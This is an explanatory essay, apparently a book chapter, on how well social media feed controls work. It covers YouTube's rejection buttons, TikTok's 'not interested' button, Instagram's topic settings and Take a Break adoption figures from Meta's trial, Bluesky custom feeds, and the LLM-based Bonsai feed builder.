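Mozilla checked whether YouTube had respected a rejection by pairing each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person. Twenty-four research assistants from the University of Exeter classified 44,434 of these pairs, counting a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. In one example from Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, a participant rejected a Fox News clip of Tucker Carlson on Justin Trudeau and later got one of Carlson on transgender people. Mozilla also used the assistants' judgments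 to train a model, which estimated similarity for the rest of the 163 million analyzable pairs.

Compared with the placebo, the "don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of bad recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. The "dislike" button prevented 12% and "not interested" 11%.

Tubefilter reports the rates behind these percentages: 39% of recommendations were bad in the placebo group, 35% after a "dislike" or "not interested", and 28% after removal from the history. Tubefilter calls these shares of participants, but they are shares of the pairs that the assistants assessed. Those pairs contain far more bad recommendations than an ordinary feed does, because Mozilla mostly chose them to cover the full range from unlikely to likely matches. Across all pairs, the model's estimate for the placebo group was about 2.3%, so even when pressing the button sent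 no message, only about one in 43 later recommendations resembled the rejected video.

That can still be enough to annoy someone. One participant removed a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from their watch history. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of similar medical stories, and eventually the grandma video again. Mozilla chose this case as an illustration and doesn't say whether the participant watched any of the others.

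Mozilla also surveyed 2,758 people about their attempts to control what YouTube showed them. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports that 39.3% saw no change, 27.6% stopped getting the unwanted videos, and 23% had mixed results.

### YouTube's objection

YouTube's spokesperson Elena Hernandez told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. She also said that Mozilla had not accounted for how YouTube's systems work.

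A viewer who rejects a video about a celebrity's divorce may be tired of the divorce, of that celebrity or of celebrities in general, and YouTube can't tell which from one press. Mozilla concedes that one press doesn't have to suppress a whole subject, and that what participants in its study watched afterwards may have justified some of the similar recommendations. The continued appearance of similar videos therefore doesn't by itself prove that the buttons are broken.

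But "not interested" should at least mean "show me noticeably fewer of these", and few people would notice a reduction of 11%. The objection also doesn't apply to "don't recommend channel", which specifies exactly what should disappear. In the placebo group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the rejected channel. In the group whose button press asked YouTube to block the channel, about 0.1% still did, when none should have. Mozilla saw the same pattern within a week of the press. Some participants may have gone back to the channel through a search, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

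I find it harder to see what Hernandez's other complaint adds. Because Mozilla assigned the messages at random and used a placebo, it could measure their effect on recommendations without knowing the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism would help explain why the effect was so small, but YouTube holds that information.

### Pressing the button forty times

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same buttons with automated accounts and got a very different result. In August 2022 they ran 140 accounts, one of which failed. Each watched forty videos on one topic: the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the political right. After that, 20% to 37% of the top ten homepage recommendations were on the assigned topic, depending on which it was. Each account then tried to remove the topic by repeating a single strategy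 forty times.

The two studies measure different things, but comparing them shows where they disagree:

| Control | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

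The results for "don't recommend channel" are close, but "not interested" goes from the least effective control to the most effective.

The number of presses probably explains much of this. Mozilla's participants rejected about five videos each, on whatever subjects bothered them, and otherwise used YouTube as usual. The automated accounts pressed up to forty times on a single topic and watched nothing in between. A block can work on the first press, but a signal that only shifts a forecast needs repetition, as in the invented score above. The results also depend on where the researchers looked. Liu and colleagues measured their 88% on the homepage, whereas Mozilla counted the homepage and the sidebar together and found the controls slightly less effective in the sidebar. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any strategy on the recommendations beside a playing video about the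 unwanted topic. If Ruth opens a video of a quarrel on YouTube, she should expect to see more quarrels beside it, whatever she has pressed before.

The samples were small, with five accounts and about fifty homepage recommendations in total for each combination of topic and strategy. The "not interested" button cut antitheist videos from 42% to 2%, or from about 21 videos to one. The exact percentages could easily have come out differently, but the button significantly reduced recommendations on all four topics.

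Their results also suggest that Hernandez's statement is too simple. After accounts blocked channels, those channels almost vanished, but other channels on the same topic still filled 16% to 24% of the homepage. When accounts pressed "not interested" instead, such channels filled at most 10%, and none in the case of the alt-right. YouTube had evidently applied the rejections to the whole topic. With enough presses, the button nearly filtered out a topic, at least on the homepage.

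Mozilla's results are probably the better guide for someone who uses the buttons occasionally. When Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults, people who had used the buttons rated the effectiveness of "don't recommend channel" at 4.1 out of 5 and "not interested" at 3.4. Mozilla found the same order, though people may also rate blocking a channel higher because they can easily see it working.

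### What happens on TikTok when the pressing stops

The newest audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), covers TikTok, whose feed plays one video after another and relies heavily on viewing behavior. The researchers ran the mobile app on simulated Android phones and found a way to copy one account's viewing history into new accounts, so that several accounts could start with the same history and then behave differently.

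In one experiment, researchers trained a TikTok account to like cooking videos and made copies of it. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it and 16% for copies that skipped it. It made up only 4.75% for copies that watched each cooking video and then pressed "not interested", about the same as for an account with no history of watching cooking. On TikTok, then, pressing the button can outweigh watching the full video, provided the user presses it every time.

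The researchers then ran fifteen longer trials, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. Pressing the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping in ten of them. In the other five, they could not detect a difference.

After 200 videos of pressing "not interested", some accounts stopped and began watching the topic again, while their twins kept pressing the button. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if the account that had stopped then got significantly more of the topic than its twin. Relapses occurred in five of the fifteen trials, compared with eleven when accounts had only skipped the videos before returning to them.

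Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026) reports that unwanted topics may reappear within minutes after users stop pressing the button. It omits that the accounts also watched every video on the topic that appeared. The topic may be less likely to return for a user who stops pressing the button because she no longer needs to and watches something else.

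A person who dismisses cooking videos and later watches them again has sometimes changed her mind, as TikTok could argue. But suppose Ruth spent Sunday afternoon clearing quarrels out of her feed, then watched three of them to the end at midnight on Wednesday. If the quarrels return in force, the system has put her revealed preference ahead of her reflective one. A "not interested" button is not a commitment device, because it doesn't bind the platform once her behavior changes.

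Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't do what it says is a "dark pattern", a design that misleads users, and violates the EU's Digital Services Act. Whether TikTok's button fits that description depends on what "not interested" means, and five relapses in fifteen trials are not enough to decide the question. TikTok had not responded to the outlet's request for comment.

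The accounts in this audit had a single interest, never developed another to replace it, and pressed the button more consistently than most people would. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that findings from such audits reproduce poorly and go out of date quickly. But Liu and colleagues had already found that persistent pressing works on another platform, so that part of this audit's result is more believable than any particular percentage. There seems to be no comparable audit of Instagram.

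The buttons are also awkward to reach, which matters if it takes many presses to change a feed. On TikTok, users have to hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu to find "not interested". In Mozilla's trial, people with a one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 for people without it. The difference was statistically significant only after Mozilla excluded the heaviest users, though the ratio stayed about the same.

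### Editing the list of topics

Topic settings let Ruth object to a subject before it appears. Instagram began testing Your Algorithm, its editable list of inferred topics, in October 2025, according to Social Media Today. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* describes a separate field for what she wants to see less of, but notes that she can't ask for fewer ads. The list also shows her what the system has inferred about her, which a "not interested" button doesn't. If she finds "celebrity feuds" on it, she can correct that inference directly instead of rejecting posts about feuds one at a time.

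But she can only correct it by topic. Users can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow, which *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) identifies as a large gap. Ruth's Sunday wish was for mostly friends and gardens, and no quarrels. She can ask for gardens as a topic, but for friends she has to use the "Following" feed, which contains no recommendations, or a "Favorites" list, whose accounts get priority in the main feed, as Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* explains. She could get close to what she wants by adding each friend to Favorites and typing "gardens" into Your Algorithm, if she knew both settings existed.

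Quarrels are harder to filter out with topic settings because a quarrel is a way of talking, not a subject. When two gardeners insult each other over peat, their posts are still about gardening. The controls Adam Mosseri has promised for moods and types of content might help.

Mosseri's main reason for offering such controls is that people once shaped their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but this tool "quietly stopped working" when recommendations took over. In the essay that Social Media Today quotes, he suggests that people feel uneasy about social media less because of the content than because "the experience is happening to them". That fits Ruth at one in the morning. It is odd, though, that she can't use the resulting feature to ask for more from the people she follows, since recommendations displaced their posts.

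Social Media Today asserts that people won't use Your Algorithm, and thinks Meta expects this too. This is opinion, since the article gives no figures for how many people have tried the setting. Its argument about incentives deserves more attention. If AI recommendations keep people on Instagram for longer, as the article says, Meta could lose viewing time when users edit their lists. That would give Meta some reason to keep the setting weak, but it doesn't show that the setting is weak.

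Other platforms offer different ways to state a preference. BANG Premier's *Instagram to provide users with more control over Reels algorithm* reports that Meta was planning a feature for Threads, its text-based app, in which users write what they want more or less of in a post tagged "dear algo". Kaplan and colleagues note that TikTok has keyword filters and a way to refresh the feed. A keyword filter is easier to check than a topic setting because users can see whether the word appears. But it misses videos that never use the word, and people on TikTok often use euphemisms to avoid suppression. Mozilla complained in 2022 that all the YouTube tools it tested let users respond to a bad recommendation but not say beforehand what they wanted.

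The method Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok would be a good way to measure how much an edited list changes the feed, if researchers could adapt it to Instagram. They could give two accounts the same history of watching quarrels, ask for fewer quarrels on only one, and compare the two feeds. They could then use both accounts to watch every quarrel that appears, to see whether the effect of a typed request lasts longer than that of pressing "not interested."

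## What happens when people choose or write their own feed?

Buttons and topic lists adjust the company's ranking. On Bluesky, Ruth can replace that ranking with someone else's or write her own. This helps some people a lot. More than a thousand people a day open one feed of research papers, and testers of Bonsai, the system that builds feeds from plain sentences, used it to remove posts that muting and blocking had missed. But most feeds people make have almost no users, and the good ones depend on unpaid work.

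### How a custom feed works

Suppose Ruth searches Bluesky for feeds about gardens and finds one called Gardening, which another user made. She pins it, and it appears in the bar at the top of her app beside the feeds Bluesky supplied. She can swipe between them.

The feed's rule runs on a computer that doesn't have to belong to Bluesky. Balduf, Tyson and colleagues (2024), in *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, explain that the company publishes a live stream of all public activity on the network, which anyone can read. The feed maker's program reads this stream and picks out posts. When Ruth swipes to Gardening, Bluesky sends the program her account identifier, the program returns an ordered list of posts, and the app displays them. Because the request includes her identifier, the program can give her a different list from everyone else's, though simple feeds give everyone the same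 one. Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, who built such a feed, note that Bluesky places no constraints on the list. (It can still remove a post from the network altogether.)

Bluesky introduced custom feeds in May 2023. According to its *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023), the company started with six of its own, and within about two months outsiders had built the vast majority of feeds. Users can also remove Discover, Bluesky's own recommendation feed, and pin another in its place. If Ruth pins Gardening but keeps Discover, she can still reach Discover with one swipe at midnight, so pinning Gardening is a weak commitment device.

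### The case for middleware

Researchers use the term middleware for third-party services that rank or filter a platform's content on the user's behalf. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) summarizes the case that Francis Fukuyama, Daphne Keller and others have made for it. On most platforms, one company ranks the posts, and a user who dislikes the result can do little except leave the platform and her friends there. If outsiders could supply the ranking, she could change her feed without leaving. A civil rights group might offer a feed focused on racial justice, and a trusted newspaper might add fact checks. Fukuyama and colleagues also argue that a government that wants to suppress speech can pressure a handful of companies more easily than many independent services.

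Scholars also foresaw problems. Outside services need data about users, which puts that data in more hands. Servers cost money, and it wasn't clear who would pay. People used to the big platforms' recommendations might find the alternatives worse, or get tired of choosing. Zhou and colleagues regard Bluesky's custom feeds as the first chance to study all this on a large scale.

### Most feeds have a handful of followers

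In January 2026 Zhou and colleagues searched 33.2 million Bluesky accounts for custom feeds and found 88,302, made by 41,955 creators. That was about twice the 40,398 feeds that Balduf and colleagues had found in April 2024.

Bluesky doesn't publish who pins or opens a feed, so Zhou and colleagues counted the people who had "liked" a feed as its subscribers. By that measure, 49,069 feeds had at least one subscriber, and the median among those feeds was three.

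| Likes | Number of feeds | Share of feeds with any likes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 37,801 | 77.0% |
| 11–100 | 9,908 | 20.2% |
| 101–1,000 | 1,239 | 2.5% |
| More than 1,000 | 121 | 0.2% |

The study also gives a total of 1,319,921 likers, which one of its tables labels "unique subscribers". That label is probably a mistake, because the total almost exactly equals the number of feeds (49,069) times the average likes per feed (26.9), so someone who liked five feeds must count five times. At most about 4% of the 33.2 million accounts had therefore liked a custom feed, and the true share is lower. But many of those accounts probably belong to people who have stopped using Bluesky, so the share among current users could be higher.

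Zhou and colleagues also counted active consumers, people who had liked both the feed and at least one of its latest 500 posts. They found none for 78.8% of feeds. That share is high partly because 44% of feeds had no likes and so could not have an active consumer. Among feeds with at least one like, about 62% had no active consumers. About a quarter of all feeds contained no posts when the researchers looked.

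Likes leave out much of how people use feeds. Ruth could pin Gardening and read it every evening without liking it, or like it once and never go back. Several creators told Zhou and colleagues that they had first made feeds just for themselves. If Ruth did that, her feed could appear in the data with no subscribers, even though it did exactly what she wanted.

The count of active consumers may also miss some of the most popular feeds. Balduf and colleagues found that certain well-liked feeds returned no posts to their data-collection account, because these feeds are personalized and the account had no history. If this also happened in 2026, those feeds would look empty. They are too few to change the percentages much, but they could account for a large share of the reading.

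### Who does the upkeep

Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools. Some creators treat a feed as a way to deliver posts, writing the rule and then leaving it alone. Others run theirs more like a club, welcoming newcomers and deciding what to do about people who misbehave. One compared the role to that of a librarian who makes sure that nobody is shouting and the books go back on the shelves.

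In two thirds of feeds, none of the latest posts were by the feed's creator. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that most creators mainly want to deliver content, though an abandoned feed would look the same.

Nearly all the feeds use keyword rules, which admit any post containing a chosen word or hashtag. Someone can therefore post about her roses and reach Gardening's readers without knowing that the feed exists. But a rule for "garden" will also admit posts about basketball at Madison Square Garden, and sellers can get in by adding popular hashtags to their advertisements. Creators can block these accounts or accept posts only from a list of people they trust. Some creators told the interviewers that they didn't fully understand the search patterns they had written and avoided changing them.

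Feed makers also have little information to help them improve a feed. Their tools show how often people load it, but readers have no direct way to comment on it and rarely do. One developer pointed out that Bluesky's own Discover feed can learn from clicks and views that outsiders don't see. Bluesky has recently started to share such data with feed makers, according to one creator, but it is of little use to anyone who can't program a recommendation system. Only three of the 24 had built such a system. Sharing the data also raises the privacy worry again, and the same developer would prefer that nobody collected it.

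Hardly anyone makes money from making feeds. The creator of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds estimated that the feed had earned $2,000 to $3,000 from advertisements in a year, and gave about half of that away. Another developer runs a tool that hosts thousands of feeds, and donations from about 150 supporters no longer cover the cost of its servers. Another creator had sent thousands of messages by hand to tell fans of a video game that feeds existed.

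Bluesky's custom feeds depend on a few volunteers, which is a weakness. In April 2024 one free tool, SkyFeed, hosted 86% of them. In March 2026 its developer wrote that SkyFeed was struggling but still hosted more feeds than any other service. If SkyFeed closed and nobody took over, a large share of Bluesky's custom feeds could disappear at once.

Ruth also has to trust whoever runs the feed she chooses. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight while dozens of people still had it pinned. Most feeds don't publish their rules, so subscribers can judge a feed only by the posts that appear. Publishing the rules would help subscribers, but it would tell spammers which words to use. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing people samples of what a feed lets in and what it keeps out, which seems a sensible compromise.

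### Two feeds that people go back to

On Paper Skygest, the feed Greenwood and Garg built, users see what the people they follow post about research papers, newest first. A post qualifies if it links to a site that hosts papers or contains at least three keywords typical of paper announcements.

From March to September 2025, an average of 1,029 people opened the feed each day and 1,614 each week. About half of the weekly users opened it on at least five days. Greenwood and Garg announced it on Bluesky and then relied on word of mouth, without advertising or paying anyone to take part.

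Roughly half of the tracked users more or less stopped using the feed after the first week. The others used it almost as much after sixteen weeks as in their second week. The analysis leaves out anyone who opened the feed five times or fewer, so the proportion of people who try it and drop it must be higher.

I think the feed works mainly because its subject is easy to recognize. A post about a paper usually links to the paper, so a short rule can find it. Users also don't have to set anything up, because the feed uses the people they already follow. Most keyword tools can't personalize a feed this way, and doing so took two computer scientists with a research interest in keeping the feed running. They also launched it when many academics had recently moved from X to Bluesky and missed the old "academic Twitter".

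The order of posts still matters in a feed that people have chosen. Paper Skygest sorts posts by time, not by quality, yet its users were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first as one that never rose above fifth place. Whoever writes the sorting rule therefore has some influence over what people notice, even if the rule is just "newest first".

A much bigger custom feed, For You, works more like the feeds that people came to Bluesky to escape. It finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows her what else they have liked recently. Its pseudonymous developer, Spacecowboy, reported in *Serving the For You Feed* in April 2026 that about 72,000 people load it each day. By comparison, about a million people like something on Bluesky on a typical day. The most-liked custom feed in January had only 50,757 likes, which again suggests that likes can understate use, though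 For You may have grown since then.

Zhou and colleagues note that For You became the most liked custom feed as they were finishing their paper. They conclude that the most popular feeds in this open system still reproduce the personalized ranking of the big platforms. This is a fair description of the method, since people choose the feed but the software infers what to show them. However, For You learns from likes, which people give deliberately, and not from how long someone spends reading an argument. Spacecowboy also sells no advertisements, and judged a recent change to the feed partly by whether it reduced how often people pressed "show less", which fell by 2.6%. Ruth might be quite happy for a feed to infer her preferences in this way.

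For You runs on a gaming computer in Spacecowboy's living room, for about $30 a month. Spacecowboy calculates that with less demanding settings, the same machine could in theory serve everyone who is active on Bluesky. So the cost of servers needn't be the main obstacle to middleware. It may be harder to find people who can write a good feed and are willing to maintain it for years.

### One request in four stages

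Ruth could also write her own feed. Suppose she gives Bonsai her Sunday wish: "Posts from my friends and about gardens, no quarrels." El Malki and colleagues describe four stages between this sentence and the finished feed.

The first is planning, in which a language model looks for suitable sources in a database of 1,277 feeds, 205 starter packs (ready-made sets of accounts) and 300 lists, and drafts searches and preferences. Ruth might see Gardening suggested as a source, "gardens" under things she strongly prefers, and "quarrels" under things Bonsai should never show. But Bonsai can't work out who her friends are from the accounts she follows, so she has to add them by hand.

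In the next step, sourcing, Bonsai collects up to 100 posts from each source from the past four days, then checks for new ones every half hour.

In the curating stage, a language model reads each post, including any pictures, and scores it from 0 to 10. Something Ruth strongly prefers should get 8 to 10, something she prefers 5 to 7, and something she didn't mention 3 or 4. Posts she wants to see less of get 1 or 2. Posts she never wants to see get 0, and Bonsai removes them.

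The model can recognize the gardeners' quarrel over peat, which a keyword rule would miss, and score it zero. It may also apply Ruth's request too literally. A friend's news about her baby mentions neither gardens nor quarrels, so it would probably score a 3 or 4 and rank below every post about tulips. Ruth can add friends as a source so that Bonsai includes their posts, but she also has to say that she wants their personal news.

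The last stage is ranking. Bonsai sorts the remaining posts by relevance, by recency and by popularity, which it calculates as

$$\text{likes} + 3 \times \text{reposts} + 2 \times \text{replies}.$$

It then combines the three orders with a weighted Borda count, a method borrowed from voting. Each post gets points for its place in each order, and Ruth's settings determine how much each order counts. In this made-up example with three posts, first place is worth two points, second place one and third place zero. The last two columns show the totals when one order counts three times as much as the others.

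| Post | Relevance | Recency | Popularity | Total, relevance × 3 | Total, recency × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of tulips | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 7 | 5 |
| Guide to peat-free compost | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | 5 | 3 |
| Friend's baby news | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 3 | 7 |

Ruth sees the tulips first if relevance matters most, or the baby if recency does. The popularity formula counts a reply twice as much as a like, so a quarrel the model missed would rise with every angry reply, much as it does on X. Unlike a user of X, Ruth can tell Bonsai to give popularity less weight.

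### Eleven days with Bonsai

El Malki and colleagues tried the system with 15 Bluesky users in July and August 2025, for a median of 11 days each. The participants built 36 feeds and regenerated them 103 times.

Many participants found posts they wouldn't have come across otherwise. For 15 of the feeds, participants asked Bonsai to filter something out, and several were pleased with the result. One participant had muted thirty keywords on Bluesky and still saw posts about politics. With Bonsai, the same person could read researchers' posts about their research without seeing their posts about politics, whereas blocking the researchers would have hidden both.

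Some participants also enjoyed being able to like or reply to a post without wondering how it would change their feed. If Ruth replied angrily to a stranger, Bonsai would not show her more arguments as a result.

Of the 15 people, four put in a lot of work and thought it worthwhile. One of them spent an extra five minutes adding particular accounts and found that this greatly improved the feed. Five were content with their first feed and made few changes. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one. Two of them were disappointed because they had asked for something Bonsai couldn't do or that another feed already did better, such as finding local people or reproducing a feed of followed accounts.

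To check accuracy, seven people each compared 60 posts with the instructions behind the feeds. They judged 70% of the posts relevant, 16% irrelevant and 7% to be posts that Bonsai should have excluded. That is a decent result for a prototype, but one unwanted post in fourteen is enough for Ruth to run into a quarrel most nights. The rate may be higher in feeds like hers, because many of the feeds in the study had no instructions to leave anything out.

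This was a small study of volunteers, all but one of them academics, with no comparison group. Several participants disliked Bluesky's own recommendations, which El Malki and colleagues concede are weaker than those of larger platforms, so even a modest improvement could make Bonsai seem better. The study is good evidence that people can get a feed they like by describing it, but it doesn't show whether they would still be using it after six months or would sleep better.

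### What language models leave people to do

In March 2026 Bluesky unveiled its own tool of this kind, called Attie. The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) reports that custom feeds used to require code and that Attie aims to remove that requirement. This slightly overstates the change, because SkyFeed already let people build feeds without programming in 2023. But language models do make building feeds much easier. A Bonsai participant with long experience of the older tools said a feed that would once have taken hours was nearly finished in five minutes. Attie was still in beta testing in September 2026, and there seem to be no published figures on how people use it.

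Even if writing a request takes no time, Ruth still has to know what she wants. One of Attie's sample requests, according to Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant*, is for electronic music and experimental sound. That kind of request is easy because it names a subject. Bonsai's participants had more trouble with requests about tone. One found it hard to describe a personal sense of humor. Another kept seeing unwanted posts that recommended some tool, but couldn't say what set them apart from the rest. Pointing at examples, as a "not interested" button lets people do, might have been easier.

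Other participants knew what they wanted but didn't like to say it. One wanted to see less about a war or other political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through the conflict. An engagement-ranked feed might have made the same change without the participant having to ask.

The result is also hard to check. Ruth will notice when a quarrel gets through, but not when the model wrongly removes a friend's post. One participant wanted to see how many posts Bonsai had collected and how many it had dropped at each step. Others couldn't tell which source a post had come from, so they didn't know which setting to change. A language model's interpretation of "quarrel" is also harder to predict than a keyword rule's matches, and participants who worked with such models were among the more doubtful about it.

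A written feed stays the same until its author edits it, so when Ruth loses interest in tulips and takes up beekeeping, she has to update her instructions. In Bonsai, editing meant leaving the Bluesky app, and participants asked for a way to correct the feed while reading it. One participant was delighted to have got rid of politics but didn't want to keep editing the settings. This participant wanted more control but admitted, "I also want to continue to be lazy in my social media experience," and hoped for a mixture of written instructions and learning from behavior.

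## How many people use the controls?

Most people never turn on these controls. The most detailed figures are for Instagram's break reminder. While it was optional, between about 0.2% and 1.8% of teenagers used it, depending on what counts as use. With so few users, the reminder could hardly change the total time teenagers spent on the app, however much it helped those who used it.

### Two rates for one reminder

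Instagram introduced Take a Break in December 2021. Users who turned it on saw a message suggesting a ten-minute pause when they scrolled for longer than a set time in one sitting. Adam Mosseri wrote in the blog post announcing it that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders in early tests kept them on.

That is a retention rate, the share of people who keep a control on after turning it on. It doesn't measure the adoption rate, the share of all eligible users who turn the control on. Adoption figures came out through lawsuits against Meta. In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took the company to trial in Oakland, accusing it of designing its apps to hook children and hiding the dangers. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that only 1.8% of teenagers used the feature "at one point", according to an internal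 document. Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed this figure.

The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* points out that the two rates are compatible. Among 1,000 teenagers on Instagram, 18 would have turned the reminder on, and about 16 of them would have kept it. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that jurors also saw a figure of 8.7% for Quiet Mode, a 2023 setting that silences notifications.

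George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, gave the jury a much lower figure for Take a Break. His team found that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had turned it on and then taken the ten-minute break, according to a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV Profit as *Ex-Meta Staffer Says 99% Of Teens Shunned Early Safety Tool*. His later review put the figure at 0.2%. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* describes the 0.165% as the share who turned the reminder on, but Bloomberg's description is more specific and probably correct.

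That difference in what counts as use may explain most of the gap. A teenager who turned on the reminder and dismissed it every time would count toward the 1.8% but not toward Volichenko's figure. Dividing Volichenko's figure by the 1.8% suggests that only about one in eleven adopters took a break, but this ratio is unreliable because the news reports give no date for the 1.8% and the two counts could be years apart.

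Lawyers for school districts suing Meta in the same court wrote in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) that adoption of Take a Break was 0.45% and that 0.26% of Instagram users used Quiet Mode.

| Control | Figure | What it counts | Share of whom | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a Break | 1.8% | Using it | Teenagers | Not given |
| Take a Break | 0.45% | Adopting it | Not given | Not given |
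| Take a Break | Under 0.165% | Turning it on and taking a break | Teenage users | 2022 or early 2023 |
| Take a Break | 0.2% | The same | Teenage users | A later review |
| Quiet Mode | 8.7% | Adopting it | Probably teenagers | Not given |
| Quiet Mode | 0.26% | Using it | All Instagram users | 2023 or later |

The Quiet Mode figures are the hardest to reconcile. If 8.7% of teenagers used it and no adults did, teenagers would have to make up only 3% of Instagram's users (0.26 divided by 8.7) for the share of all users to be 0.26%. If any adults used it, teenagers would have to make up even less. Even 3% seems far too low for an app so popular with young people, so the two counts must also differ in something else, such as the date, the countries covered or what counts as using the setting.

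Even a small percentage of Instagram's teenage users can be a lot of people. When Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, cross-examined Volichenko, he suggested that hundreds of thousands of teenagers had taken breaks, and Volichenko agreed. If 0.2% of teenage users is at least 200,000 people, Instagram had at least 100 million teenage users, so the figures presumably cover the whole world.

### Meta's account

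Mosseri conceded that the pop-ups "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". But he called the low initial uptake "entirely moot" because Meta had made the reminder the default for teenagers in late 2024. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* that he also objected to the states' focus on a single feature when Meta had launched many others.

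Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), published before the trial, lists many of those features and accuses the plaintiffs' lawyers of quoting out of context. It gives no adoption figures for any of the features, although such figures would be the simplest answer to a complaint about selective evidence.

According to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*, Stekloff asked Volichenko whether a communication about the reminder had been a sham. Volichenko replied that it was accurate and that the team had reached its goal, but that he hadn't thought the goal was ambitious enough. Meta settled with the states before the trial finished, without admitting wrongdoing, so the jury never weighed the competing figures.

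### From adoption to minutes

The effect of an optional control on total use depends on how many people turn it on, how many keep it, and how much those people cut back. Instagram's figures supply the first two. For the third, one can borrow the 16% by which limits that people set for themselves reduced their use in the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues:

$$0.018 \times 0.90 \times 0.16 \approx 0.0026.$$

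Total teenage use would fall by about 0.26%. If teenagers averaged an hour a day on Instagram, that would be a little over nine seconds a day each. Raising retention from 90% to 100% would save one more second, whereas doubling adoption would save another nine.

The 16% needs a small correction because it is an average over everyone the researchers offered limits to, including the 11% who never set one that would have restricted their earlier use. If the whole effect came from the other 89%, those people cut their use by about 18%. That figure already allows for people who later gave up their limits, so multiplying by retention would count the dropouts twice. The corrected result is $0.018 \times 0.18$, or about 0.32%, which is still tiny.

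A larger problem is that the experiment tested a stronger tool than Take a Break, which only shows a message that a teenager can dismiss. The participants were also adults who had help setting their limits. All this suggests that a 16% cut is too high an estimate for the reminder. However, teenagers who turn it on may be heavier users than average. If they spend twice as long on Instagram as other teenagers, the same percentage cut removes twice as many minutes.

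If we start from Volichenko's 0.2%, which already excludes people who ignored the reminder, total use would fall by only 0.03%, or about one second a day.

Meta seems to have expected something similar. In their filing, the school districts' lawyers cite internal documents in which the company predicted that more than 99% of teenagers would not use the reminder, and concluded that an optional version would have no effect on time spent on Instagram. Meta can measure quite small effects. The same lawyers cite a 0.29% fall in time spent when it hid like counts. But the 0.26% calculated above applies only to teenagers, so it would be a smaller share of Instagram's total and harder to detect.

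If everyone used the reminder, the fall would probably be smaller than the figure of about 14% that the same sum gives, because people who choose a control differ from people who don't. In the limits experiment, the people who had wanted to cut down benefited most. Teenagers who set a break reminder for themselves are probably more like that group than like their classmates. A teenager who never asked for the reminder has less reason to keep it or to put the phone down when it appears.

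Retention in the limits experiment was close to Instagram's. In the final three weeks, 78% of people who could set limits still had one, which is about 88% of those who had ever set a limit that would restrict them. By this measure, keeping users seems to have been easy in both cases. But adoption in the limits experiment was roughly fifty times as high as the 1.8% for Take a Break.

High retention can also make a control look more effective than it is. HabitLab's users often kept the tool but chose easier and easier obstacles. A teenager who dismisses every Take a Break message has little reason to find the setting and turn it off, so she can remain in the 90% without ever taking a break.

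### Figures for other controls

Apple and Google do not seem to publish how many people set limits with Screen Time or Digital Wellbeing. In the limits experiment, the researchers excluded the 5% of their sample who already used an app to limit their phone use. But everyone in the sample had answered an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram, so the figure may not hold for other people.

It is similarly unclear how many people use parental controls on Instagram. Meta says parents can limit a teenager to as little as 15 minutes a day, but not how many do. According to SBS, Mosseri could not recall in court whether the company had ever disclosed the percentage of teenage accounts with parental controls turned on. A useful figure would also separate parents who have only connected to their child's account from those who have set a limit.

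More people use feedback buttons at least once. Among the Kuaishou users described earlier, about 29% did. In Mozilla's YouTube trial, about 27% of participants, all of whom had installed a browser extension for studying unwanted recommendations, rejected at least one video. The total number of presses can also mislead. A small minority of Facebook users reportedly did most of the hiding, so a company could truthfully announce a huge number of hidden posts even if most people had never used the button.

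The best figures on feeds that people choose come from Bluesky, where at most 4% of accounts had liked a custom feed. No one seems to have published how many Europeans use the profiling-free feeds that the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer, or how many people have edited their topics in Instagram's Your Algorithm.

### Why people leave the controls off

People may leave a control unused because they don't know it exists, find it too much effort, doubt that it works, or don't want it. Each reason calls for a different response: telling people about the control, making it easier to reach, improving it, or leaving them alone.

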